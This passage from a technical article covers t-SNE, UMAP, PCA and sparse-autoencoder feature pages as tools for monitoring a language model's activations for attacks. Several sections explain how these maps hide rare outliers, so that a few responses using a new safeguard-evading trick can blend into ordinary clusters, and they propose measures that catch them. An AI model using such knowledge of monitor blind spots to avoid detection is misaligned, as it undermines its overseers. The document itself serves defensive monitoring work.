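where *d*ᵢ₁ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, whose similarity is therefore always 1. Software chooses σᵢ so that the *k* similarities add up to log₂ *k*, or about 3.9 for 15 neighbours. Everything outside the *k* neighbours gets zero. UMAP then merges the two directions into one value, μᵢⱼ = *a* + *b* − *ab*, where *a* and *b* are the similarities each way.

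On the map, similarity is ν = 1 / (1 + *αd*^(2*β*)), with constants α and β that the user can adjust. The published objective is to minimise

−Σ [μᵢⱼ log νᵢⱼ + (1 − μᵢⱼ) log(1 − νᵢⱼ)]

UMAP minimises a sum of two terms. The first pulls similar responses together and the second pushes dissimilar ones apart. If UMAP minimised this sum perfectly, similarities on the map would match those in the data.

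It would take too long to compute the push between every pair, so the software samples. It picks a pair of neighbours with probability μ, pulls them together, and pushes one of them away from five randomly chosen points. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, worked out what this procedure minimises on average. The pull has the intended strength. The push between two points, which should have a weight of 1 − μᵢⱼ, has instead a weight of

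(*D*ᵢ + *D*ⱼ) · *m* / 2*n*

where *D*ᵢ is the total similarity of response *i* to all others, usually close to log₂ *k*, and *m* is the number of random points. For 100,000 responses and the default settings, this comes to about 0.0002. For most pairs the published weight is 1, so the push is roughly 5,000 times weaker than the objective states.

A weaker push changes the map's target similarity for each pair to μ / (μ + push). The target is 0.9998 for a close neighbour with μ = 1, 0.998 for a weak one with μ = 0.1, and 0 for non-neighbours. UMAP's careful calculation of similarities therefore reduces to a yes or no for each pair, depending on whether one point is among the other's *k* nearest neighbours.

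Damrich and Hamprecht confirmed this with data on cells from developing worms. When they reversed the similarities, so that a cell's most distant neighbour counted most, the map was much the same or slightly better. They also gave UMAP 1,000 points from a flat, two-dimensional ring and used the ring itself as the starting layout. UMAP still squeezed it into a thin circle. UMAP's published objective was lower for a layout with all points infinitely far apart than for UMAP's result, so the software minimises something else. Thin threads on a UMAP map may therefore be bands that the method has squeezed.

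The same analysis helps explain how UMAP responds when the same constant is added to every squared distance. The addition leaves each response's neighbours in the same order, and UMAP uses little other information about the distances. When Bergam and colleagues ran UMAP on the cell data and its impostor, both maps showed the same clusters, though in different positions. UMAP was also unstable on nearly equidistant points. Adding a single point at the centre disrupted UMAP less than t-SNE, but adding several could still change the shapes of UMAP's clusters.

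### Measuring the quality of a map

Researchers usually judge a map by comparing neighbourhoods on it with neighbourhoods in the data. *Trustworthiness* measures the extent to which a response's *k* nearest neighbours on the map are also its neighbours in the data, so it is low when the map puts unrelated responses together. *Continuity* measures the extent to which a response's neighbours in the data are still its neighbours on the map, so it is low when the map splits a group.

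The usual formula for trustworthiness is

*T* = 1 − 2 / (*nk*(2*n* − 3*k* − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (*r*(*i*, *j*) − *k*)

The inner sum covers the false neighbours of *i*, meaning points among its *k* nearest on the map but not in the data. The rank *r*(*i*, *j*) is 1 if *j* is the nearest response to *i* in the data, 2 if it is the next nearest, and so on. Continuity uses the same formula with the map and the data swapped.

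A map can score high on trustworthiness despite many errors because the formula penalises each false neighbour according to how far down the ranking it comes in the data. For example, if an hour's 4,170 responses are mapped and scored with *k* = 10, all ten map neighbours of every response could be false, but if they rank about 100th on average in the data, trustworthiness is still 0.98. If they rank about 500th, it is 0.88, and a random scatter of points scores about 0.5. A score of 0.98 is good evidence that the map has the right general neighbourhoods, but an engineer who clicks on the point next to a known attack may still find something unrelated.

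Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2025) show in *Necessary but not Sufficient* that such scores can mislead. They trained one neural network to predict a quality score from a point's position, and another to lay out the data to raise the predicted score. They ran 480 experiments across six data sets, four projection methods, four neighbourhood sizes and five targets (four individual scores and all four together), measuring 17 scores each time. Many of the resulting maps were useless, with points piled up along the edges, yet scored almost as well as the original maps or better.

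The table gives two of their results for images of handwritten digits, with trustworthiness as the target. Isomap is an older projection method. Distance consistency is the share of points that lie closer to the centre of their own class than to the centre of any other class. Neighbourhood hit is the share of a point's neighbours on the map that have the same label as the point.

| Score | Isomap, original | Isomap, altered | t-SNE, original | t-SNE, altered |
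|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Continuity | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| True neighbours | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Distance consistency | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Neighbourhood hit | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.68 |

The altered Isomap layout did keep more true neighbours, so the scores were accurate, but they do not measure whether a person can see the structure of the data in the picture. Machado and colleagues processed some altered maps a little further to add rings, dumbbells and clouds of outliers that do not exist in the data, and the scores barely changed. Slides by Telea (2025) show a similar case, in which trustworthiness fell only from 0.99 to 0.98 but the overlap between map neighbours and true neighbours fell from 0.37 to 0.13.

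Machado and colleagues conclude that a low score is a good reason to reject a map, but a high score is not enough to accept one. They think a bad map with a high score could arise by accident but consider this unlikely, so their results do not show that ordinary maps with high scores are bad. They recommend also measuring distance consistency, neighbourhood hit, the share of true neighbours, and the correlation between map distances and real distances, since these fell most often in the altered maps. The first two require labels, and none of the four detected every bad map.

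An average over the whole map also doesn't show where the errors are. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues recommend scores for individual points, which software can show as colours on the map. An engineer could then see that one cluster is reliable while the region next to it is not.

Scores of this kind don't show why an expected group is missing. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) separates calculating similarities from drawing the map, and checks the similarities against known labels before drawing anything. For each response, *precision* is the share of its total similarity that goes to responses with the same label, and *recall* is the share of the other responses with that label that it has any link to. Suppose the operator has labelled 50 responses as attacks, and UMAP links one of them to 15 others, 12 of which are attacks. If all the links are equally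 strong, precision is 0.8 and recall is 12/49, or 0.24. The attack will probably appear among other attacks, but the 50 may split into several groups. If precision were close to zero, no layout based on these similarities could show the attacks as a group, and the operator would need to change the distance, the number of neighbours or the data.

### Repeating the projection

t-SNE and UMAP both use random numbers, so two runs on the same data can give different maps. Fixing the random seed makes the picture repeatable but does nothing to make it more accurate.

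In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) measured this variation for UMAP on 31 data sets, with 1,000 runs on each of the smaller ones. Before comparing two maps, they shifted, rotated and resized one to fit the other as closely as possible. Some data sets gave nearly the same map every time. For others, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run, so analysts who each ran UMAP once could have reported different numbers. Nylund and colleagues propose plotting each point at its median position across many aligned maps. For one data set whose cluster count had varied, the median map showed the real clusters without anyone picking a favourable run. Median maps scored about as well as single ones on most quality measures.

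Repeating a projection does not expose errors that appear in every run. The researchers gave UMAP points from a three-dimensional normal distribution, which forms a single smooth cloud. All the maps showed dense patches and gaps that do not exist in the distribution, and the median of 1,000 runs looked almost identical to a single run. UMAP had magnified chance variations in the sample, and every run used the same sample. Repeating the projection would therefore have made an analyst more confident in a false pattern.

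Detecting this requires changing the data between runs. Nylund and colleagues added random noise to the data, or left out some of the points, before each run and then took the median. Noise of 1% to 5% reduced the false patterns with little effect on quality scores. Larger changes made local neighbourhoods worse but often improved scores for clusters and overall distances. Nylund and colleagues also tried five ways of drawing the variation, such as an ellipse around each point showing how far it moves, but did not test whether people read these charts correctly.

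Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026), in *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, compared how several methods respond to resampling the points, duplicating outliers and adding noise. They made ten altered copies of the data at each strength of change and tracked how trustworthiness, continuity and other scores changed. t-SNE generally scored higher than UMAP on their five data sets, but a high score on the original data did not guarantee a stable picture. For the data on developing worms, noise at a strength of 0.02 made t-SNE's separate paths of cell development merge near the centre of the map.

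PCA gives the same map every time for the same data, but it was sensitive to outliers. When the researchers duplicated outliers equal to 1% of the worm data, only one of several visible paths remained clear. At 10%, the average continuity of the most sensitive points fell from 0.87 to 0.76. Multidimensional scaling, an older method designed to match all pairwise distances, improved under the same test, possibly because the duplicates gave more weight to rare cells that had previously counted for little.

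Hasan and colleagues set no threshold for acceptable change, because it depends on what the map is for. In the running example, the operator could redraw the day's map ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the responses each time, and count how often the members of a new group stay together. Software should also compare the distances within the group and around it in all 4,096 dimensions, since a group that stays together in every map may still differ only slightly from its surroundings.

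## Which questions a projection can answer

A map that preserves neighbours may be good for finding similar responses but useless for judging how different two groups are. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) sorts the uses of projections into seven tasks and names the methods that suit each. The tasks come from published papers on visual analytics, the field that builds interactive systems for exploring data. The monitoring questions below come from the running example. MDS is multidimensional scaling, the older method designed to match all pairwise distances.

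| Task | What the viewer does | Monitoring question | Suggested methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood identification | Finds the points most similar to a given one | Which responses resemble this flagged one? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Outlier identification | Finds points that don't fit any group | Did any response today resemble nothing else? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Cluster identification | Finds groups of points | Do the refused requests form groups? | t-SNE, UMAP |
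| Point distance investigation | Judges how different two points are | How far is this response from a known attack? | PCA, MDS |
| Class separability investigation | Judges how distinct labelled classes are | How cleanly do attacks separate from ordinary requests? | PCA, MDS |
| Cluster distance investigation | Judges how similar two groups are | Is the new group closer to coding questions or to attacks? | PCA, MDS |
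| Cluster density investigation | Compares how tightly packed groups are | Are the responses in the new group nearly identical? | PCA, MDS |

To identify neighbours, outliers or clusters, a viewer mainly needs to know which points are close together, and t-SNE and UMAP roughly preserve this. The other four tasks are about amounts. PCA and MDS treat distance as a continuous quantity, so a larger gap on the map is more likely to mean a larger gap in the data.

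The suggested methods are better than the alternatives but may still do a task badly. PCA, for example, can draw distant groups on top of each other. MDS compares every pair of points, or about 5 billion distances for a day's 100,000 responses. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that MDS is slow and that PCA is less faithful when the data do not follow a normal distribution.

t-SNE can also miss clusters, as Yang and colleagues found. In some of their examples in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021), a layout with a better score on t-SNE's own objective showed the groups less clearly, so running the software for longer would not have helped.

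### What people could read from twelve kinds of map

Much of the evidence about what people can read from these maps comes from a user study by Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*. They projected eight data sets with twelve methods and showed the resulting 96 maps to 60 people, mostly graduate students. All the points were grey, except where the task required the researchers to highlight some in red. People answered by drawing a loop around points with the mouse, and did four tasks:

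1. Mark every well-separated group.
2. Mark the group that a highlighted point belongs to.
3. Mark the group nearest to a highlighted group.
4. Mark the densest group.

Precision is the share of marked points that belonged to the correct group, and recall is the share of the correct group that people marked. Precision falls when a map merges two groups, because people mark both, and recall falls when it splits a group, because they mark only part of it.

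| Task | Highest precision | Average precision, all 12 methods | Average recall, all 12 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find groups | UMAP, 89% | 69% | 67% |
| Find a point's group | UMAP, 86% | 67% | 74% |
| Find the nearest group | UMAP, 44% | 32% | 60% |
| Find the densest group | t-SNLE (a linear version of t-SNE), 41% | 29% | 46% |

t-SNE came second on the first two tasks, with a precision of 85% on both. This is good support for using t-SNE and UMAP to find clusters.

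The results for distance only partly support Jeon and colleagues, who cite this study as evidence that people judge distances between clusters more accurately with methods like PCA. UMAP had significantly higher precision than PCA (44% against 39%), but PCA had much higher recall (74% against 54%). MDS did significantly worse than PCA on both measures. The density results support them better, since people did significantly better with MDS than with t-SNE or UMAP.

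People judged distance and density badly with every method, which matters more for monitoring. The data sets contained three to eight groups. Someone who saw all the groups perfectly and picked one at random would average about 28% precision for the nearest group and 21% for the densest. The actual averages were 32% and 29%. The comparison is rough, because overlapping groups also lower precision, but it suggests that an engineer should not read either property from a map. Software can compute the distance between two groups exactly and print it.

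The test conditions were also easier than those an operator would face. The largest data set had 1,083 points, and none had more than 194 dimensions. Xia and colleagues picked data whose groups were visible with at least one of the methods. Eight methods had an important setting to tune, so they asked 20 other students to choose among five versions of each map, and told them how many classes the data contained and how large each one was. An engineer looking for an unknown kind of response would not have this information.

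People also ranked the maps by how well the groups separated. They liked UMAP and t-SNE best, and their rankings agreed fairly well with their precision at finding groups (a correlation of 0.73). But the rankings don't measure whether a map's distances are right. UMAP was the favourite, even though people often picked the wrong nearest group when using it.

### How analysts choose a projection

Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 visual analytics papers that used projections, and counted a projection as misused if its method does not preserve the property that the task depends on. t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31. About 44% of the papers gave no reason for the choice of method. Misuse was rare in papers about finding neighbours, outliers or clusters, and much more common in papers about distances, separability or density. UMAP had the highest rate of misuse, but about half the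 uses of PCA and MDS were also misuse.

The counts depend on the table of suggested methods. If UMAP is as good as PCA for finding the nearest group, as the user study's precision scores suggest, some of the criticized papers used a suitable method. Jeon and colleagues also had little choice but to judge each method by name, because almost none of the papers reported their settings. They note that a setting such as t-SNE's perplexity can change which tasks a map suits. *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 133 papers on unreliable projections, lists poor settings and unstable methods among the causes of error.

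Interviews with 12 practitioners help explain the pattern. Eight had tuned the settings of t-SNE or UMAP by hand to get an attractive or easily interpreted map with well-separated groups. Four of them did not understand what the settings did. Three used UMAP because they feared reviewers would criticise anything less familiar. One said, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification." Two had asked ChatGPT for a recommendation.

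Jeon and colleagues also interviewed eight specialists in projection methods. Five attributed reliance on t-SNE and UMAP to their polished, well-maintained libraries, which many alternatives lack. Two thought people are naturally drawn to clear clusters, which these methods exaggerate.

Tuning a projection by eye is particularly risky for a monitoring display. An engineer who tries ten settings and keeps the map with the clearest cluster has selected for clusters, whether or not the data contain any. The operator should choose the settings using recorded data with known groups, then keep them fixed and show them on the display.

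PCA is more common outside visual analytics. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, counted citations in 21,249 papers from fields other than computer science, mathematics and engineering. t-SNE, PCA and UMAP were the three most cited methods overall, but UMAP was among the top three only in biology and medicine. They then closely read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business, in which PCA was much more common than t-SNE or UMAP.

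The kind of data probably explains part of the difference. Among papers that reported the number of dimensions, the average was 12 in physics and 19 in business, compared with 751 in chemistry and 2,186 in biology. PCA loses less information when it has fewer dimensions to drop. Activation vectors with 4,096 numbers are closer to the biological data, so PCA's popularity in physics is a weak reason to use it here.

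Cashman and colleagues also recorded what the papers used their maps for. About 65% compared several clusters, and only 7% discussed outliers. Many concluded from distinct groups on a map that the measurements could distinguish, for example, types of honey. The absence of visible groups is just as hard to interpret. In one of the chemistry papers, PCA failed to separate three species related to turmeric, but a method that used the species labels separated them with the same measurements. Likewise, attacks may be scattered across a PCA map even though a probe can identify them.

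Some of the biology papers took a safer approach. The researchers first coloured the points by a known property, such as cell type, to check that the map separated what it should, and only then by the property they were studying. An engineer can do the same with known attacks before looking for new groups. A map that groups the known attacks has passed one test, but if it scatters them, she has no reason to trust it with unknown ones.

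### Noticing an outlier and measuring it

Jeon and colleagues consider t-SNE suitable for finding outliers, yet Bergam and colleagues proved that a t-SNE map cannot show how extreme an outlier is. The two claims partly concern different tasks, since an engineer might want to notice that a response doesn't fit in or to measure how far it is from everything else. The proof rules out measuring, but an outlier could still appear visibly apart on the map, even though its distance from the other points would mean little.

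The evidence that t-SNE helps people notice outliers is weak. Jeon and colleagues cite a study by Xia and colleagues that did not test outliers. In its closest task, participants identified the group a highlighted point belonged to, and the researchers chose points near the edges of their groups. Jeon and colleagues define the task of identifying outliers to include deciding whether a point belongs to a group or is an outlier, for instance to find items with doubtful labels. t-SNE may well be good for that, but a response unlike any the operator has seen before is a different kind of outlier.

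Bergam and colleagues' experiments suggest that t-SNE often hides this second kind completely. Besides the test in which frauds disappeared among ordinary financial records, they added 1,100 distant points to a set of 2,225 news articles. t-SNE placed the distant points among the articles, so the topics on the map stayed as distinct as before. In a similar test with two artificial groups and up to 100 outliers, t-SNE made the outliers look like part of the groups. PCA showed them as outliers, but fitting them into the layout left less room to show the groups.

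The number of similar outliers also matters. At a perplexity of 30, t-SNE spreads each response's similarity over roughly 30 others. If only five responses use a new trick to get round the safeguards, most of their similarity goes to ordinary responses, which pull them in. Fifty responses that use the same trick can be one another's neighbours and may form a separate cluster. A t-SNE map is therefore more likely to reveal a new attack once it has become common than during the first few attempts.

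Monitoring requires a measurement that an alarm can compare with a limit. Software can measure the distance from each new response to its tenth-nearest older response in all 4,096 dimensions. Using the tenth-nearest is safer than using the nearest, because one odd response in the records would make a second, similar one look normal if only the nearest counted. Before measuring, the operator has to standardise the coordinates and check that distances vary enough to be informative.

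### The dispute in single-cell biology

Biologists have argued about these maps more than anyone else, because they often use t-SNE or UMAP to plot cells by the activity of thousands of genes. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter argued in *The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics* (2023) that the maps are too distorted even for exploring data. According to a summary by Bergam and colleagues, Chari and Pachter found that the maps often misrepresent both neighbourhoods and clusters. They also fitted cell data to the outline of an elephant, and by some measures of distance the resulting plot was no worse than the t-SNE or UMAP maps.

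In *The Art of Seeing the Elephant in the Room* (2024), Jan Lause, Philipp Berens and Dmitry Kobak replied that those measures were too limited. They agreed that t-SNE and UMAP do not preserve distances, but found that both methods kept neighbours and cell types together better than the elephant did. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) defends the maps as a way to find things worth investigating. Its examples from its authors' own work include groups of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts and a common precursor of two cell types. Kobak and Leland McInnes, one of UMAP's creators, are among its authors, so it is not a neutral source, but such discoveries count in favour of the maps if other methods later confirm them.

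In a 2024 blog post, the statistician Rafael Irizarry urged biologists to stop putting UMAP plots in their papers, though he accepted that UMAP is useful for exploring data. A researcher exploring data can check what a plot suggests against the original data, but a reader who sees only the published figure usually can't.

Since both sides accept that distances are unreliable, much of their disagreement is about how accurate neighbourhoods have to be. In the digit images described earlier, the share of true neighbours on a t-SNE map was 0.44. A critic can object that many of the neighbours are false, and a defender can answer that a random layout would have kept almost none of the true ones. For an engineer looking for responses to read, 0.44 may be good enough, because she will discard the false neighbours as she reads. That share would be far too low for deciding automatically which responses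 to block.

### Methods that preserve more than neighbours

The same field produced densMAP, a version of UMAP that also preserves density. It measures each point's typical distance to its neighbours, both in the data and on the map, and adds a term to UMAP's objective that rewards a high correlation between the two distances. A loose group in the data should therefore look loose on the map. In the running example, this could help distinguish a script that sends nearly the same request thousands of times from a varied group of users asking about the same topic.

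Other methods, such as TriMap, PaCMAP and UMATO, try to preserve global structure, meaning the distances between far-apart points and groups, better than UMAP does. *DREAMS* (2025) aims to preserve both local and global structure. Jeon, who helped develop UMATO, and colleagues recommend densMAP for work that needs both. They illustrate the advantages of densMAP and UMATO with a two-dimensional data set, which can be mapped perfectly, unlike activation vectors. An operator should test these methods on recorded activations before replacing UMAP, and still print important distances as numbers.

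### When the map moves but the model has not

A monitoring display has to let operators compare one day with the next, which is hard if they draw a new UMAP map every night. The group of coding questions might be at the top left on Tuesday and at the bottom right on Wednesday even if the model hasn't changed, because UMAP's layout can change from run to run. Some specialists recommend starting each run from a PCA layout, which makes the maps more consistent but doesn't guarantee that they will match.

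The operator can measure how much of the movement comes from the method. Software includes the same 5,000 reference responses in both nights' data, then aligns the two maps, as Nylund and colleagues did. It also aligns two maps of Tuesday's data, each drawn from the reference responses and a different random half of Tuesday's other responses. If the reference responses move as much between the two Tuesday maps as they do from Tuesday to Wednesday, the movement isn't evidence that the traffic changed.

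Keeping the map fixed solves this problem but can hide new kinds of response. If PCA's directions are saved and reused, a familiar response always lands in the same place, but a new kind may differ from the others only along directions that the map leaves out.

In the earlier example with ten axes of variance 100 and 4,086 of variance 0.1, suppose a new kind of response is 60 units from the average along the third axis. On the map it lands among ordinary responses. Software can detect it from the squared distance between the response and the plane of the map:

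*r*² = ‖*x* − average‖² − *y*₁² − *y*₂²

Here *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the response's map coordinates. For ordinary responses, *r*² averages about 1,209 with a standard deviation of about 400, if the data follow a normal distribution. A response of the new kind adds 3,600 to *r*², or about nine standard deviations, so it would stand out on a chart of *r*² even though it doesn't on the map.

This measure can also miss a shift along one of the quiet axes. A shift of 5 units there is 16 times the axis's normal variation but adds only 25 to *r*². If software instead divides each squared deviation by its axis's variance before summing, the same shift adds 250 to the total. That is almost three standard deviations of the total, which is borderline for one response but clear for a group.

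Parametric versions of t-SNE and UMAP can also keep the map fixed. They train a neural network to turn an activation vector into map coordinates, and the operator can apply the trained network to later responses. Some of the papers that Jeon and colleagues reviewed use parametric methods for this reason, especially for data that arrive continuously. But the network was trained only on past responses and gives every new one a position on the map, so it may well put a new kind of response in the middle of a familiar group.

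Dynamic t-SNE, which Paulo Rauber, Alexandre Falcão and Alexandru Telea published in 2016, draws all the maps together and penalises movement between them:

total = Σₜ KLₜ + (λ / 2*n*) Σᵢ Σₜ ‖*y*ᵢ(*t*) − *y*ᵢ(*t* + 1)‖²

KLₜ is the usual t-SNE objective for time *t*, and *y*ᵢ(*t*) is the position of item *i* on that map. The maps are independent if the weight λ is zero, and if it is very large, nothing moves even when the data have changed. Aligned UMAP also keeps items that two maps share in similar positions. Both methods need the same items to appear more than once, but each response in the running example occurs only once. The operator would have to supply a fixed reference set, and the penalty would apply only to that set.

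| Approach | A familiar response | A new kind of response | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| New t-SNE or UMAP map each day | May move anywhere | May form its own group | Exploring one day's data |
| PCA with saved directions | Stays in place | May overlap familiar ones | Comparing days, with a chart of *r*² |
| Parametric t-SNE or UMAP | Stays in place | May land in a familiar group | Showing familiar groups live |
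| Dynamic t-SNE or aligned UMAP | Moves little if it is in the reference set | May form its own group | Comparing a few days or model versions |

### Comparing model versions

A fixed map becomes less reliable when the model is updated. Training can change the directions that represent a concept, so all the points may shift or rotate even if the relationships among responses stay the same. Saved PCA directions, or a network trained on the old version's activations, may then put every response in the wrong place. Aligning the maps would help only if the operator has run the same texts through both versions.

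*Emblaze* (Sivaraman, Wu and Perer, 2022) describes a tool for this kind of comparison. It takes several sets of vectors for the same items, for instance from two models or two layers, and draws a projection of each. An animated scatterplot moves the points from one layout to the other, and a slider lets the user stop halfway. Users can also align the layouts on a chosen group to make its surroundings easier to compare.

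Thousands of moving points would be hard to follow, and many would move only because of the projection, so Emblaze also compares each item's neighbours in the original vectors. It draws trails for points whose neighbours have changed a lot, and suggests groups that may be worth examining. In one example, Sivaraman and colleagues compared 50,000 words in vectors trained on three collections of text. When they selected words about winemaking, they found more neighbours related to wine as a leisure activity, such as "tastings" and "Sonoma", in the vectors trained on Twitter.

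Before building Emblaze, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed nine people who worked with embedding vectors. All nine had used methods like t-SNE or UMAP, but many were sceptical of them. One found t-SNE useful mainly when a model had already learned what they wanted it to, because the picture was then easy to interpret. Others saw only a "blob of points" when they had no labels. Many preferred to pick an item they knew and list its nearest neighbours in the original vectors. The researchers later tested Emblaze through case studies with experts, which provide some evidence that people find it useful, but they did not measure whether it helps people detect more real changes.

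The operator can use the same principle without animation. Software runs 5,000 reference texts through both model versions and finds each text's ten nearest neighbours in each version. If seven of the ten are the same, the text scores 0.7. Rotating all the vectors doesn't change the score if the distance is Euclidean or cosine. To know what is normal, the operator needs scores for earlier pairs of versions that caused no trouble. Reading the texts with the lowest scores is more informative than watching the whole cloud move.

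### Alarms to compute in the original space

Alarms should not depend on the positions of points on a t-SNE or UMAP map. An alarm triggered by points appearing in an empty region would go off after a harmless redraw, and would miss a new attack if the method placed it inside an existing group. Software should compute the measures below from the standardised activation vectors and set control limits from recorded data.

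| Event | Measure in 4,096 dimensions | What the map can add |
|---|---|---|
| A response unlike any before | Distance to the tenth-nearest older response | Little, since t-SNE often hides such points |
| A new group of responses | Number of today's responses that are far from older ones but close to one another | A view of the group and similar responses to read |
| A familiar group grows | Number of responses nearest to that group's average vector | A coloured group that is easy to find |
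| A group moves towards known attacks | Distance between the two groups' average vectors | Nothing reliable |
| A group becomes more uniform | Average distance between its members | A rough impression, with densMAP |
| Attacks become harder to separate | AUROC of the probe on a labelled sample | Examples of attacks among ordinary requests |
| A new model version relates texts differently | Share of the ten nearest neighbours that stay the same | An animated comparison, as in Emblaze |

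A modern graphics processor can compare an hour's 4,170 responses with 3 million older ones in well under a minute. The comparison requires about 12.5 billion distances, or roughly 50 trillion multiplications. Approximate search methods are even faster.

After an alarm, the engineer can open a map that highlights the responses that triggered it. She doesn't have to find the unusual group by eye, and can use the map to choose which nearby responses to read. Next to the map, the display should list each highlighted response's nearest neighbours in the original vectors, so that she can check whether the points near it on the map are really similar.

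## Displays of features and circuits, and tests with people

An engineer who finds an unusual group of responses can check which sparse autoencoder features are active in it. To learn what a feature responds to, she can open its feature page, which collects several small charts and lists about it. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the internals of language models, has feature pages for many published autoencoders.

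### The parts of a feature page

Feature 4858 in layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google DeepMind, is a simple example. It comes from an autoencoder with 16,384 features, as many as in the running example. Another language model, gpt-4o-mini, labeled the feature as occurrences of the term "page" and its variations. The feature's display page lists the output words that the feature makes more likely, from "page" (2.45) down to "getPage" (1.90), and, separately, those it makes less likely. The feature is active on about 3 tokens in 10,000 (a density of 0.030%). The sample behind the display has 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, so about 1,400 tokens activate the feature.

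A complete feature page also has a histogram of activation values and text examples in which colour marks the tokens that activate the feature.

| Part | How it shows the values | Task | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | Bar height for the number of tokens, horizontal position for the activation value | Characterise distribution | Good, if it leaves out zeros |
| Text examples | Strength of a colour behind or under each token | Find the tokens that activate the feature | Good for finding tokens, poor for reading values |
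| Output words | Printed numbers in a sorted list | Find extremum, retrieve value | Good |
| Density | Printed number | Retrieve value | Good |
| Label | Words | Locate a feature among thousands | Quick, but depends on the label being right |

The histogram has to leave out zeros because a bar for the inactive tokens would be more than 3,000 times as tall as all the other bars combined. Colour shows exact values poorly, but here the engineer mainly needs to see which word stands out.

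The numbers beside the output words are easy to misunderstand because they usually measure only the feature's direct effect on the output. Gemma 2 2B has 20 more layers after layer 5, and these can use the feature in ways the list doesn't show.

The hardest task on the page is working out what the text examples have in common, which takes careful reading whatever visual encoding is used. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes SAEfarer, a tool that helps by letting users type their own text and see whether it activates the feature. An engineer who thinks a feature responds to sports statistics can test the idea on a sentence about the weather that is full of numbers.

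### Named attributes again

A correctly labelled feature is a named attribute, so an engineer can sort or filter responses by it, or check whether it correlates with refusals. Software still has to pick the features worth examining.

SAEfarer does this for models that sort text into categories. Kerrigan and colleagues demonstrate it on a model that classifies news articles as World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech, with an autoencoder of 6,144 features. The user picks a predicted category and a true one, such as Business and Sci/Tech for technology articles that the model mistook for business. SAEfarer then sorts the features by the share of the articles activating each one that have this error. A feature that is active in 200 articles, 60 of them with the error, scores 30%.

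The same ranking could help the operator in the running example improve the probe. Suppose reviewers have read 1,000 flagged responses, or about 20 days' worth, and marked each as harmful or harmless. For each feature, software could calculate the share of the flagged responses containing it that were harmless. The features with the highest shares would suggest topics that confuse the probe. A feature active in only three of these responses could easily score 100% by chance, so the operator should rank only features active in some minimum number of responses, such as 30.

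Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking counts weak and strong activations equally and shows only correlation. To test whether a feature causes an error, engineers can set the feature's activation to zero, rerun the model and see whether the error disappears.

Another approach starts from a concept. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAE Semantic Explorer, which covers about 65,000 features in each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, or 1.7 million in total. The user loads a list of concepts, such as animals and foods, and the software retrieves the features whose labels have a similar meaning. The user then has to look through only a small part of the collection.

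The tool shows the retrieved features on a UMAP map and in a network diagram beside it. To build the network, software covers the features with overlapping balls in the original space. Each ball becomes a node, and a line joins two nodes if their balls share a feature. In one example, two features about music albums that were nearest neighbours in the original space appeared apart on the map but in the same node of the network. Another node, on the border between food and animals, contained features for sugar, honey and bees. Yan and colleagues did not test whether the network helps people understand features better. The search also depends on the labels, so a mislabelled feature may never appear.

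### What the top examples hide

Most feature pages open with the texts that activate the feature most strongly. Kerrigan and colleagues show that these texts can be misleading. The strongest examples for one feature were all about nuclear weapons, but at lower activations it responded to international conflict in general. Another feature seemed to represent the Space Shuttle, but its weaker examples included a sentence about someone being "shuttled" from one place to another.

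This matters for monitoring because weak activations are often the most common. Suppose a feature labelled "nuclear weapons" is active in 100 responses in an hour, ten of them strongly. Nine of those ten are about nuclear weapons, but so are nine of the other 90. A chart of all active responses would show 100, although only 18 fit the label, while a chart of only the strong activations would show ten and miss half of the 18. The feature page should therefore show a few random examples from each part of the histogram, so that the operator can choose a sensible threshold. SAEfarer already lets users select a range of activation values.

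The choice of texts can also mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons in BERT, an older language model. Among questions from the website Quora, the ones that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples described historical events and began with dates. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Anyone who saw only one of these collections would have been confident in a wrong explanation of the neuron.

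The researchers then looked at 25 randomly chosen neurons, using four collections with about 625,000 sentences in total. Two people judged whether sets of ten sentences had anything in common, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or chosen at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples and in 14% of the random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

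Patterns appeared in 82% of the sets of top examples for random directions in activation space, just as often as for neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest in any direction are likely to resemble one another. A clear theme among a direction's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that direction to represent the theme.

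The experiment did not include sparse autoencoder features. The problem may be smaller for them because researchers train them to be easier to interpret than neurons. But an operator who relies on published feature pages takes a similar risk. Neuronpedia's examples for feature 4858 come from a general collection of text, which may differ greatly from what users send to a chatbot. The operator should collect new examples from real traffic, including several languages and kinds of request.

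### Checking the labels

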